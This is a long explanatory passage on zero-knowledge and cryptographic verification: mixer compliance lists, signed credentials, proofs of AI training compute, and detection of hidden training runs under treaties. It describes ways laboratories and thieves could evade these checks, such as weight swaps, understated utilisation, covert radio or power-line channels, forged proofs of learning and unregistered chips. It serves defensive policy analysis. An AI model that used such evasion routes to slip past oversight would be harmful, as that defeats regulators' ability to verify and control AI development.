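None of these cases depended on whether a user could prove where her money came from, so they don't settle whether a bank may rely on an approved set. Banks must also identify their customers, which 0xbow doesn't do, according to The Defiant, so a proof from Privacy Pools could at most replace the check on where the money came from.

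Users also have less reason to provide a proof now that Tornado Cash is legal to use again. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Links Default Wallet Privacy to User Security*, the foundation's toolkit for private wallets listed integrations for both in October 2026. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a vendor's blog, maintains that regulated institutions still won't accept money from a mixer that can't separate clean funds from dirty ones. If that's right, users still have an incentive to provide a proof, but it now comes from the exchanges' own policies.

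### When clean money turns out to be stolen

A user of Privacy Pools proves that her deposit is on a list. How strongly this suggests that the money is clean depends on how well and when the list's provider screened the deposit.

Railgun, another mixer, runs a similar check. DL News describes how Railgun rejected a hacker's stolen crypto, so the hacker could only send the money back. But Railgun holds new deposits for just one hour, and *Tracing bad funds through shielded pools*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that bad funds have since got through. Users can pay each other privately inside the pool, so once bad funds are in, nobody can tell whose balance is tainted. A longer delay would catch more thefts but also annoy more honest users.

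A thief can also exploit a list that covers deposits but not their history. In a scenario from *zkMixer (2025)*, the thief deposits stolen coins, withdraws them to a new address without a proof of innocence, and deposits them again from that address. The second deposit isn't on the list of bad ones, so the thief can withdraw it with a valid proof. A careful provider would reject any deposit of coins withdrawn from a mixer without a proof of innocence. 0xbow may ask for such a proof when money arrives from Tornado Cash.

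A provider that learns of a theft late can remove the deposit from its list. The removal takes effect at once because the pool accepts only proofs against the latest root, but it doesn't affect money that has already been withdrawn. The old proof is still valid and shows that the deposit was on the list on the day of the withdrawal. A shop that wants to know whether the deposit is on today's list has to ask for a new proof, which the user can make in Buterin and colleagues' design if she has kept s.

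The forum post proposes a way to trace tainted money inside a pool. Every balance would carry an encrypted record of the deposits behind it. If one of those deposits turned out to be stolen, only the owner could read that entry and separate the tainted part. The scheme needs a group of key holders whom everyone trusts not to decrypt the rest.

### Signed credentials

Buterin and colleagues mention that several banks could maintain an approved set containing only their own customers' deposits. A customer who proved that their withdrawal came from this set would show that one of the banks had already checked their identity, without revealing who they are or which bank it was.

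Signed credentials apply the same idea to people. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks a person's documents once and signs a digital record of the results. The holder keeps the record on a phone and can later prove individual entries from it. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet that can do this.

In the simplest method, the issuer hashes each entry, such as "over 18: yes" or "country of residence: Spain", together with a separate random number, and signs the list of hashes. To prove to a website that she is over 18, the holder sends the signed list, the age entry and that entry's random number. The website checks the signature, hashes the entry with its random number and checks that the result is on the list. It cannot learn her name or address from the other hashes.

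However, the signed list is the same every time she shows it, so two websites can recognise her by comparing records. To prevent this, the issuer can give her many copies with different random numbers, and she can use each copy once. Alternatively, she can give a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a list with a valid signature from the issuer and an entry showing that she is over 18, without revealing the list or the signature to the website. Google has built such proofs into Google Wallet for age checks, and published the code in 2025.

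Neither method ensures that the record is true. If the passport office accepted a forged birth certificate, the proof of age will be valid but the age will be wrong, and the website can't detect the error because it never sees the certificate.

People can also use credentials that aren't theirs. To prevent copying, an issuer can tie each credential to a secret key inside the phone's hardware, which must sign a fresh random number from the website to show that the right phone took part. A teenager can still borrow an older brother's phone, and an adult could run a service that answers age checks for thousands of strangers. Strong privacy makes such a service harder to detect, because each check appears to come from a different person. Buterin and colleagues' once-a-month rule suggests a defence. The holder's software hashes her secret together with the current month and proves that it did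 so correctly. If a website receives the same hash twice in a month, it can detect that the credential is being reused, but it can't link her visits from one month to the next.

Revocation is the other difficulty. An issuer may need to cancel a credential because the holder has moved house, lost her phone or been caught with forged papers, though some facts, such as being over 18, don't change. The issuer can let credentials expire after a few days, which means constant renewals, or publish a list of revoked ones. A website can look up an ordinary credential's serial number on the list, but a zero-knowledge proof hides that number, so the holder must also prove that hers isn't listed. The website has to require the current list, or someone whose credential was revoked yesterday could pass by using last week's.

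### What an auditor has to do first

An audit of an AI model could work the same way, with the auditor as the issuer. A laboratory might prove that every file it trained on was on an auditor's approved list, without revealing the files to the regulator. But someone must first have checked those files for whatever the regulator is worried about. If the auditor only ran a keyword search, any problematic files it missed are on the approved list, and the proof will still be valid.

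Tests and safeguards need the same kind of inspection. A low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge is reassuring if a biologist has read the questions and thinks they are hard in the right way. Proof that a particular filter ran on every request provides little assurance until someone has tried to get dangerous requests past it. A proof system cannot make these judgements, but it can spare the laboratory from repeating the inspection for each new regulator, which is useful when every inspection exposes its secrets to another outsider.

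The choice of auditor also matters. Regulators in different countries may trust different auditors, and a laboratory could satisfy two regulators by proving that its data is on both approved lists. With only one auditor, every laboratory would depend on that auditor's standards and could lose its approval overnight, as the holders of fxUSD did.

Auditors will sometimes have to withdraw an approval, for example after learning that a test's questions leaked into the training data. Proofs that relied on the test will still verify, so regulators would need an up-to-date list of withdrawn approvals and a rule for models already in use. Depositors rejected by 0xbow can take their money back to where it came from, whereas a laboratory can take a model off its own servers but can't recall weights it has already published.

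## A zero-knowledge design for proving training compute

An auditor can read a sample of training files, but nobody can follow a large training run operation by operation. Training the largest version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe how a laboratory could prove such a total without revealing its data, weights or model structure. They haven't built the system, but they offer a design, cost estimates and a list of thirteen open problems.

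A training run repeats one step many thousands of times. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. Then a calculation called backpropagation, which takes about twice as much computing as the prediction, works back through the model's layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error. The training program uses the results, called gradients, to adjust every weight slightly. A proof of training has to cover all of these calculations.

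### Earlier proofs of training

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved complete training steps for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, in less than a second per step. VeriLoRA, a more recent system, works on language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it proves only fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove each step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If a laboratory proves every step, the work grows in proportion to the number of steps (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025).

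These systems also reveal too much. According to Balan and colleagues, the public program that checks the proof contains the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. In Sun and colleagues' system, for example, the laboratory and the regulator agree on the network's structure and learning rate beforehand.

The new design mainly addresses a third problem, which is that the earlier proofs are about an imitation of training. Proof systems calculate exactly with whole numbers, but GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the GPU rounds after almost every operation. The earlier systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers, for example by storing 0.15 as 9,830 parts in 65,536. The proof is then exact, but it describes the converted model. If the laboratory trains its real model in floating point, small differences build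 up over thousands of steps, and the two models end up with different weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore guarantees its training steps only within "quantization/approximation tolerances".

A laboratory could avoid the mismatch by training its real model using whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that proofs would then require much less computation, but that no leading model was trained entirely this way.

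### Checking the GPU's own arithmetic

Rounding is a problem because it makes the order of additions matter. BF16, the 16-bit format in which most large models store their weights, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so adding a second 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs keep running totals in a 32-bit format, where the same thing happens with larger numbers.

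Freivalds' algorithm, a quick check for matrix multiplication, would reject work that the GPU did correctly. It compares two results that come from adding in different orders, so in floating point they differ slightly.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues go back to recalculating, but only for a small random sample of the entries in a product of two matrices. Each entry is calculated by multiplying a row of one matrix by a column of the other, pair by pair, and adding the results. The proof program repeats this for each sampled entry in the same order as the GPU. It splits each floating-point number into a sign, an exponent and a string of digits, all whole numbers, and checks that the GPU followed the standard rules for multiplying, adding and rounding. The proof system still uses only whole numbers, but it proves a statement about the floating-point calculation.

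Each multiplication and addition takes an estimated 90 constraints (the range is 50 to 150), which are the small equations that a proof has to satisfy. One typical matrix product in Llama 3.1 has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, and each entry takes 16,384 multiplications. Checking all of them would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints. At the design's assumed rate of a billion constraints a second on 1,024 GPUs, proving this one product would take almost 14 hours. Checking a sample of 4,605 entries would take about seven seconds.

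Repeating the GPU's calculation requires the GPU to produce exactly the same bits every time. Ordinary training doesn't do this, because thousands of threads add their partial results in whatever order they finish. The laboratory therefore has to switch to slower settings that fix the order.

### What the laboratory commits to

Before training, the laboratory publishes one hash that combines commitments to its dataset, its starting weights and a training specification. The specification lists every operation in a training step, with the size of each matrix, the number format, the order of additions, how the work is divided among GPUs and the random seed used to shuffle the data.

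The program that checks the proofs is public and works for any model. It receives the model's specification as a secret input and confirms that the specification matches the published hash. The auditor therefore never learns the model's structure, but can infer the number of layers and the approximate size from the public record. The program rejects any operation that isn't in its vocabulary.

During the run, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate results in each layer. At every step, the laboratory publishes these roots and a commitment to the updated weights. Each step's entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so the laboratory can't change one entry without changing all the later ones.

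So far every commitment comes from the laboratory, which could make up a consistent set for a run that never happened. To get independent evidence, the auditor installs a device called a tap on the network cables connecting the thousands of servers used in a large run. The servers constantly exchange results, and the tap hashes this traffic as it passes. Because the calculation is repeatable, the laboratory can later show that the committed step would have produced exactly the messages the tap hashed.

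As a stopgap, the servers' own network cards could keep the record and sign it with a key held in hardware. This would be easier to deploy but would require trusting the card's manufacturer and software. Neither version can record traffic between GPUs inside the same server. The security analysis also assumes that the tap hasn't been compromised and isn't colluding with the laboratory, so the auditor has to trust the tap as well as the mathematics.

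### The first step and the random challenges

The auditor first tests whether the commitments correspond to a working training program. It picks random items from the committed dataset, and the laboratory runs one training step on them from the committed starting weights. The laboratory then proves that it used those items and followed the specification. It couldn't have prepared the result in advance, because it published the commitments before learning which items to use.

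Later steps get random challenges, which work as follows.

1. The auditor names a step, a table of results within it and a set of random entries.
2. The laboratory loads the stored weights for that step and runs it again on its own GPUs.
3. For each chosen entry, it gives the proof program the row of inputs, the column of weights and the result, along with the hashes that connect them to the published Merkle roots.
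4. The proof program checks those hashes and recalculates the entry. If the value also travelled between servers, the program checks that it appears in the tap's record.
5. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and verifies it in milliseconds, without seeing any of the numbers.

The laboratory must not know in advance which steps the auditor will check, or it could cheat on the others. The auditor therefore commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the laboratory's record is frozen. The seed determines which steps the auditor checks, so the auditor can't change the selection later.

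Storage makes this harder. One copy of Llama 3.1's weights takes up 810 gigabytes, and the cost estimate allows for keeping the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. If the auditor reveals the seed at the end of a 100,000-step run, it could ask about any step, and keeping the weights from all of them would take 81 petabytes. The laboratory could instead save occasional copies and recompute the steps in between, or it could divide the run into short windows, each with its own seed, and settle all the challenges for one window before deleting its data. In every case, the auditor has to count a missing answer as a failure, because if it picked another step instead, the laboratory could claim to have lost the data that would expose it.

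### What the samples catch

If a fraction f of the entries in a table are wrong, the chance that k random samples miss all of them is (1 − f)^k. The default of 4,605 samples works very well against large deviations and poorly against small ones:

| Share of entries that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them all | Samples needed to reduce this to 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10^-20 | 4,605 |
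| 0.1% | about 1% | 46,052 |
| 0.01% | about 63% | about 460,000 |

In the matrix product above, 0.01% of the entries is still more than 3,000 numbers. It isn't clear what a laboratory could gain by altering so few, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the smallest useful deviation as an open question. The design uses a smaller sample of 500 entries for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. GPUs don't keep the intermediate results of attention in memory, so checking a single entry means redoing a long calculation. A sample of 500 would miss a 1% deviation about 0.7% of the time.

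The auditor also has to choose a step in which the laboratory cheated. If the laboratory cheats in 1% of the steps and the auditor checks 1,000 at random, the chance of missing all the cheating is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. This risk is small, but much larger than 10^-20. If the laboratory cheats in only one step out of 100,000, it has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

A laboratory may need to fake only one step to cheat. Suppose it has secretly trained a better model with the same structure elsewhere. Partway through the declared run, it swaps in the better model's weights, publishes the new hashes and continues honestly. Checking a few weights at every step would probably expose such a crude swap, because an honest step changes each weight only slightly. The paper also mentions a future version that would prove every step, which would remove the problem but require more computation.

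### The running FLOP counter

To prove a limit on compute, the laboratory adds a maximum, F_max, to its commitments before training. The proof for each challenged step then includes a running total,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max,

where f(t) is the number of operations in step t. The proof program works out f(t) from the private specification. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and d columns by one with d rows and n columns, for example, takes about 2 × m × d × n operations.

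For a language model like Llama, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token that the model reads, and backpropagation takes twice as many operations again. With 405 billion parameters, a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

If the run has 100,000 equal steps, each one adds 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. The counter would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 at step 26,316. If the laboratory had declared a maximum of 4 × 10^25, it could continue through step 105,263 but could not produce a valid proof for any later step.

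The counter adds up the operations in a description rather than measuring what the GPUs do, so its total is only as reliable as the evidence that the description is true. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider several ways a laboratory could understate its compute and find that each leaves a fairly obvious trace.

Layers wider than declared would change the shape of the Merkle tree for the starting weights, and opening one weight in the wrong place would reveal the change. Extra layers would produce gradients that don't match the declared model. Extra steps would leave more exchanges between servers in the tap's record than the published steps account for, and the auditor could find them by counting.

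A few random checks of training steps can detect extra data. If the laboratory trains on ten times as much data as it committed to, 90% of the steps use data that isn't in the commitment. Two checks miss this with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Reaching the same confidence takes seven checks for twice as much data and 49 checks for 10% more data. The paper estimates that proving a compute limit would therefore cost only $15,000 to $25,000 in challenges.

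That list doesn't cover the swapped weights described above, or a similar trick with the starting weights. The laboratory doesn't have to show that its starting weights are random, so it could start with an already trained model, and the counter would leave out the compute used to train that model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of the starting weights' origin to a later version.

### Where the 2–10% estimate comes from

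The paper estimates that the whole system would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1.

| Part | Estimated share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | measured on a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | target for improved software |
| Proofs for challenged steps | about 0.33% | calculated from assumed proving speed |
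| Storing the last 100 sets of weights | under 0.1% | calculated |

The largest item is the only one based directly on measurements, but they come from eight GPUs and a much smaller model. Its range reflects the length of the training texts. The slowdown was 1.6% at 2,048 tokens, 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192, so it might well be higher with longer texts. The tests also left out a common way of dividing the work, in which the GPUs within a server share each matrix multiplication. The settings available to make this method repeatable reduce communication speed between those GPUs by at least 64%. The authors think that the effect on total training time would usually be small and that custom software could remove it, but nobody has written that software yet.

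For hashing, a less optimised version of the software adds 1.6% to 3.3%, which is about twice the figure in the table.

The estimated cost of the proofs depends on how much the auditor wants to check. Proving a full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost around $14,000, while checking one operation would take 20 seconds and cost $12. Spending 0.33% of the training budget would pay for 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers, and ten full-step proofs. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget.

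Even the estimate for proving a full step seems optimistic, because it assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. A run that processes 15.6 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps averages about 156 million tokens per step. The auditor could choose one small batch at random within a step, but that would add another layer of sampling and another chance to miss something.

### The 500,000-fold estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the prevailing estimate, which they attribute to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). They present that estimate, roughly 500,000 times the ordinary computation, as the overhead for training, but Baker and colleagues calculated it for running a finished model.

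Their calculation starts from zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They assumed that the proof covered one token. Without a proof, the same type of GPU can generate 668 tokens a second, or about 536,000 in 803 seconds.

Xia and colleagues, however, list the 803 seconds as the time for a whole prompt of 2,048 tokens. Dividing by 2,048 reduces the ratio to about 260, which is probably too low because a GPU reads a prompt much faster than it generates text. Reading 2,048 tokens with this model takes about 5 × 10^13 FLOP, which should take such a GPU around a third of a second. The overhead would then be a factor of a few thousand, not far from VeriLoRA's factor of a thousand.

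Even with the corrected figure, the new design looks far cheaper, but mainly because it proves far less. Most of the 2–10% goes to repeatable training and to hashes that let the auditor challenge any step later, not to proofs. If the laboratory had to prove all 100,000 steps at $14,000 each, the proofs would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. Those proofs would still check only a sample of the entries in each step. By the paper's figures, proving every multiplication in a single step would take about 5.5 × 10^18 constraints, which would occupy 1,024 GPUs for some 170 years.

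This is a reasonable trade-off for a regulator, since tax inspectors and accountants also work from samples. But the two overhead figures are for different guarantees. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof makes it practically impossible to lie about any part of the computation, while this design makes it risky to lie about a large part of it.

### The thirteen open problems

The authors expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years to design, certify and install special verification chips. Their forecast depends on several research communities making coordinated progress on the thirteen problems, and they don't claim that all thirteen are solvable.

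The riskiest part is backpropagation. Sun and colleagues produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for 10 million parameters in 2023, and VeriLoRA proves backpropagation through much larger models, although it updates only the add-on. The paper's overview is therefore wrong, as written, to state that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million parameters or more. The detailed version of the problem is narrower. It requires a proof for a language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, matching its gradients bit for bit. The published systems don't meet that standard. Xia and colleagues found in November 2026 that the provers they measured all converted their models to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers first. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that a fundamental obstacle here would force them to redesign the protocol.

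Two other problems concern how much computation the proofs require. One is to reduce the 90 constraints per multiplication, perhaps to between 30 and 50. The other is to find a replacement for Freivalds' algorithm that tolerates rounding. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have since made progress on the theory in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*. In their proofs, the prover and verifier both round their numbers, and the verifier learns that the claimed result is close to the exact answer.

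This guarantee differs from matching the GPU's bits, but it would be enough for many purposes and might even let laboratories skip the slow settings that make training repeatable. However, an honest prover has to be far more accurate than the error that the proof rules out. In Das and colleagues' analysis, the number of extra digits this requires grows roughly in line with the number of layers in the calculation. Training in 16-bit numbers leaves few digits to spare, so it isn't obvious that their method would work for a model with over a hundred layers.

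A second group of problems concerns the hardware. Each type of GPU adds and rounds in its own way, so each currently needs its own hand-built checking circuit. The slow settings for attention need a faster replacement. Nobody has built an open, formally verified tap that can hash 400 gigabits a second. There is also no stable rule for matching bytes on the cable to numbers in the model, and without one the auditor can't compare the tap's record with the laboratory's commitments. Traffic inside each server needs its own monitor.

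Hardware errors could also look like cheating. GPUs occasionally make undetected bit-flip errors, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use, so a run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain about 100 to 1,000 of them. An honest laboratory could fail a challenge because of one such error. An auditor would need some way to distinguish these errors from deliberate changes that a dishonest laboratory blames on faulty hardware.

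The laboratory also needs software that turns its ordinary training code into a specification. A mistake in that software would be annoying but fairly safe, since it would make an honest laboratory's proof fail but wouldn't help a dishonest laboratory pass.

The last three problems involve kinds of training that leading laboratories use but the design doesn't cover. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the model selects them as it runs. A specification written in advance can't list the exact calculation, so the laboratory would also have to commit to these selections at every step and prove that the model made them correctly. The proof would take less computation than for an ordinary model of the same total size, because only the active sub-networks need checking.

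In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives scores for them and trains on the results, so its training data doesn't exist before the run and can't be part of the opening commitment. The laboratory would have to commit to the random seeds used to generate the answers and prove that the model produced them. If another model gives the scores, that model's training needs a proof too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, which a simple program can score.

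Training across several data centres is harder to audit in practice, because different companies may control different parts of the network. The auditor needs a tap on every link between the servers and a way to combine the records. It also needs to know about every site, because it can't tap a cluster that the laboratory hasn't declared.

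## Finding training compute that was never declared

If the owner of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 FLOP a second, secretly used 1% of them for training, those 100 GPUs would reach 10^24 FLOP in 116 days. According to Gloria Z, 10^24 FLOP is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about three years, which is probably too slow to be worth hiding. But 1% of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs would reach it in 58 days. If 10^15 is the GPU's peak speed, all these times would roughly double, because training typically achieves around half the peak.

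A zero-knowledge proof about the declared run would not reveal any of this, since every statement in the proof would be true.

Attestation has the same gap, because it covers only the virtual machine that produced it. It doesn't rule out another virtual machine on the same server or show how busy each GPU was. Gloria Z points out that a laboratory's attestations and declarations could make every GPU look fully occupied with approved work while some of the capacity was used for other work.

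*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the overview by Baker and colleagues, divides undeclared compute into hidden work at data centres inspectors know about and work at data centres they don't. A cheater could use either, so inspectors have to look for both.

### Checkpoints as evidence

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early plan for finding hidden training runs. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, and inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the laboratory would have to produce the transcript of a permitted training run that led to those weights, including the data, settings and intermediate results. If 1% of the chips had taken part in a hidden run, checking 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time, because the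 chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

The plan needed a way to tell a real transcript from a forged one, and *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) had suggested a method. The laboratory saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. The verifier picks some checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. It has to allow small differences because ordinary GPU training isn't exactly repeatable.

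The method was secure only if forging a proof took at least as much computation as honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon challenged this, and in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues forged proofs more reliably and with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. They concluded that a provably robust version requires a better understanding of how deep learning works. Baker and colleagues still see a use for repeating parts of a run, with extra requirements such as verifiably random starting weights, but they warn that new attacks remain possible.

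### Recording what goes in and out

A laboratory can create checkpoints after the fact, but it can't do the same with network traffic if someone else recorded a hash of the traffic as it passed. The zero-knowledge design for training uses such records to support a proof about one declared run. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, uses them as the main evidence about everything a group of GPUs does.

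The system is meant for a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China. It encloses perhaps a few hundred GPUs so that data can enter and leave only through monitored cables.

1. A tap on each cable hashes the traffic without interpreting it. Only the hashes go to the inspecting country.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which states what each stretch of hashes contains, such as the answer to a particular request.
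3. Later, the inspecting country picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching traffic into an isolated auditing cluster at the same site.
4. The cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, and repeats the computation that supposedly produced it.
5. If the results match, the cluster checks whether the work followed the rules, for example by using an approved model. It reports little more than whether the sample passed.

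Hidden work would then appear as traffic that the operator can't explain. If a group of GPUs is supposed to be answering users' questions but sends a newly trained model the size of Llama 3.1 out through the cable, no list of requests would account for those 810 gigabytes. The operator can't delete the hashes, because the other country already has them, and can't find innocent data that matches them.

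Repeating the computation exactly requires a record of the GPU type, the weights, the software versions, how the GPUs divided the work and how many requests they processed together. When a model is answering users, only the last item varies from moment to moment, so the operator has to log just one extra number.

Training is harder to monitor because thousands of GPUs constantly exchange huge amounts of data. The enclosure might have to contain the whole cluster. Otherwise, taps would have to cover the much faster internal links, probably by recording random samples.

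### Avoiding chips that both sides must trust

Cankaya advises giving very low priority to the idea of a monitoring chip that both countries trust, although such a chip would make all this simpler. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

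In Cankaya's design, each side instead relies on its own computers. The auditing cluster consists of at least three systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspecting country and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and no result leaves until their results match. The operator also receives a copy of everything the taps send out and recomputes the hashes, so it would notice if a tap was leaking secrets. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones without computing logic, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which either side can examine under a microscope.

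Even the GPUs that repeat the computation don't need to be trusted. A small trusted device sends them the inputs and compares their output with the result the operator claimed. It withholds the claimed result from the GPUs, so a rigged GPU can't fake a match.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the auditing cluster, so that none of the inspecting country's computers would have to handle the operator's secrets. Cankaya keeps the proofs as a "plan B" until they mature.

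The slowness of these proofs matters less if inspectors check only a sample of requests. At zkLLM's speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If every sampled request passed, the inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all requests broke the rules.

But that is a percentage of the recorded requests, and the percentage of computing that went to forbidden work could be much larger. A hidden training run that sends nothing through a tap isn't in the sample.

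### Work that stays inside the enclosure

A cheater could leave the hidden model where it is and communicate with it by radio or through signals on the power line. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to make such channels very slow, below kilobits per second, than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out 810 gigabytes of weights would take about 200 years, but the channel could still carry about 125 characters of text per second, enough to send out the model's answers.

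Inspectors could also test whether the GPUs have room for a hidden model. They would fill all the free memory with random data and then ask for random pieces back. A server using the space for something else would have to fetch the data from another machine, which takes one or two microseconds instead of about a tenth of a microsecond. Filling the working memory of a whole group of GPUs would take tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can be used to identify which server holds the data from the response time.

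Another approach is to compare the work that the GPUs could have done with the work that the laboratory declared. Baker and colleagues give a formula for this:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per GPU-hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that an efficient program achieves. Electricity meters can show how many hours the GPUs were active, and the laboratory has to explain any hours left over.

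Utilisation varies greatly between programs, so a laboratory could hide a run by understating its utilisation. Suppose it declares a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total for Llama 3.1, and says that its GPUs achieved 40% of their peak of 10^15 FLOP a second. This accounts for 26.4 million GPU-hours. If the GPUs really achieved 50%, the run took only 21.1 million. The other 5.3 million would be enough for a hidden run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the EU's threshold. Inspectors could assume a high utilisation to prevent this, but then an honest laboratory with slower software couldn't account for all its hours.

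Power measurements can narrow the uncertainty because different kinds of work draw power in different patterns. But they are unlikely to reveal a hidden 1%, since Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors leave significant margins of error, and aim to catch only the use of thousands of chips over several months.

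Features built into the chips could be more precise. For example, each chip could securely count the job records it produces, so that the laboratory couldn't omit one without being detected. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined attack.

### Data centres that nobody declared

None of these measurements helps with a building that inspectors don't know about. An inventory of chips is probably the most useful evidence in that case. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, inspectors would check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. If a laboratory had moved 2,000 of its 200,000 chips to a secret site, inspectors who asked to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 95% chance of picking a missing one. If it had moved only 100, they would have to ask for about 6,000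 to have the same chance. The factory's and seller's records provide an independent check on the inventory, as customers do at a cryptocurrency exchange.

Chips sold before the inventory began leave a serious gap in monitoring. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation and that governments might be unable to find many of them. Monitoring can't reliably detect hidden training runs small enough to use only these untracked chips. That size limit has probably risen since, as NVIDIA alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Baker and colleagues.

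Inspectors would therefore want several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: chip security features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Chip inventories help cover undeclared sites, which taps and sensors miss, and site inspections and satellite images add supporting evidence.

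| Evidence | What it can catch | How a cheater might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Unreported jobs on monitored chips | Break the chip's security |
| Network taps | Traffic that declared work doesn't explain | Use a hidden channel |
| Power meters | More GPU time than declared work needs | Understate the software's efficiency |
| Chip inventory | Registered chips missing from declared sites | Use old or unregistered chips |
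| Site inspections | Hidden rooms, extra cables and undeclared equipment | Choose a site that nobody suspects |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Build underground or use many small sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Involve only a few loyal people |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even without the operator's cooperation | Use strong counterintelligence |

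Whistleblower programmes need the least new technology. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 529. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit an inspectors' office, where they could privately check their employer's declarations. If everyone went for the same length of time, a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. But a secret run on 100 GPUs might involve only a handful of people, and fewer will probably be needed as AI takes over more of the engineering.

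### Domestic regulators and rival states

A domestic regulator needs much less of this machinery. As Shavit notes, it can require companies to keep records and can seek civil and criminal penalties for violations. A laboratory that wanted to hide a large run would have to deceive its chip supplier and electricity company or persuade them to lie, and keep its own staff quiet. The regulator can reasonably start with sales records, power bills and attestations, and inspect sites where these are inconsistent. It may be most likely to miss training done abroad, where a laboratory could rent GPUs from a company that doesn't have to answer the regulator's questions.

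When rival states inspect each other, a government and all of its companies may be working together. Attestations then provide little assurance, because the operator has physical access to the machines and its government may be able to pressure the chip maker that issued the keys. Employees who speak to foreign inspectors may need asylum. The inspecting country may also be trying to steal the model, so the operator must be able to check every device the inspectors install.

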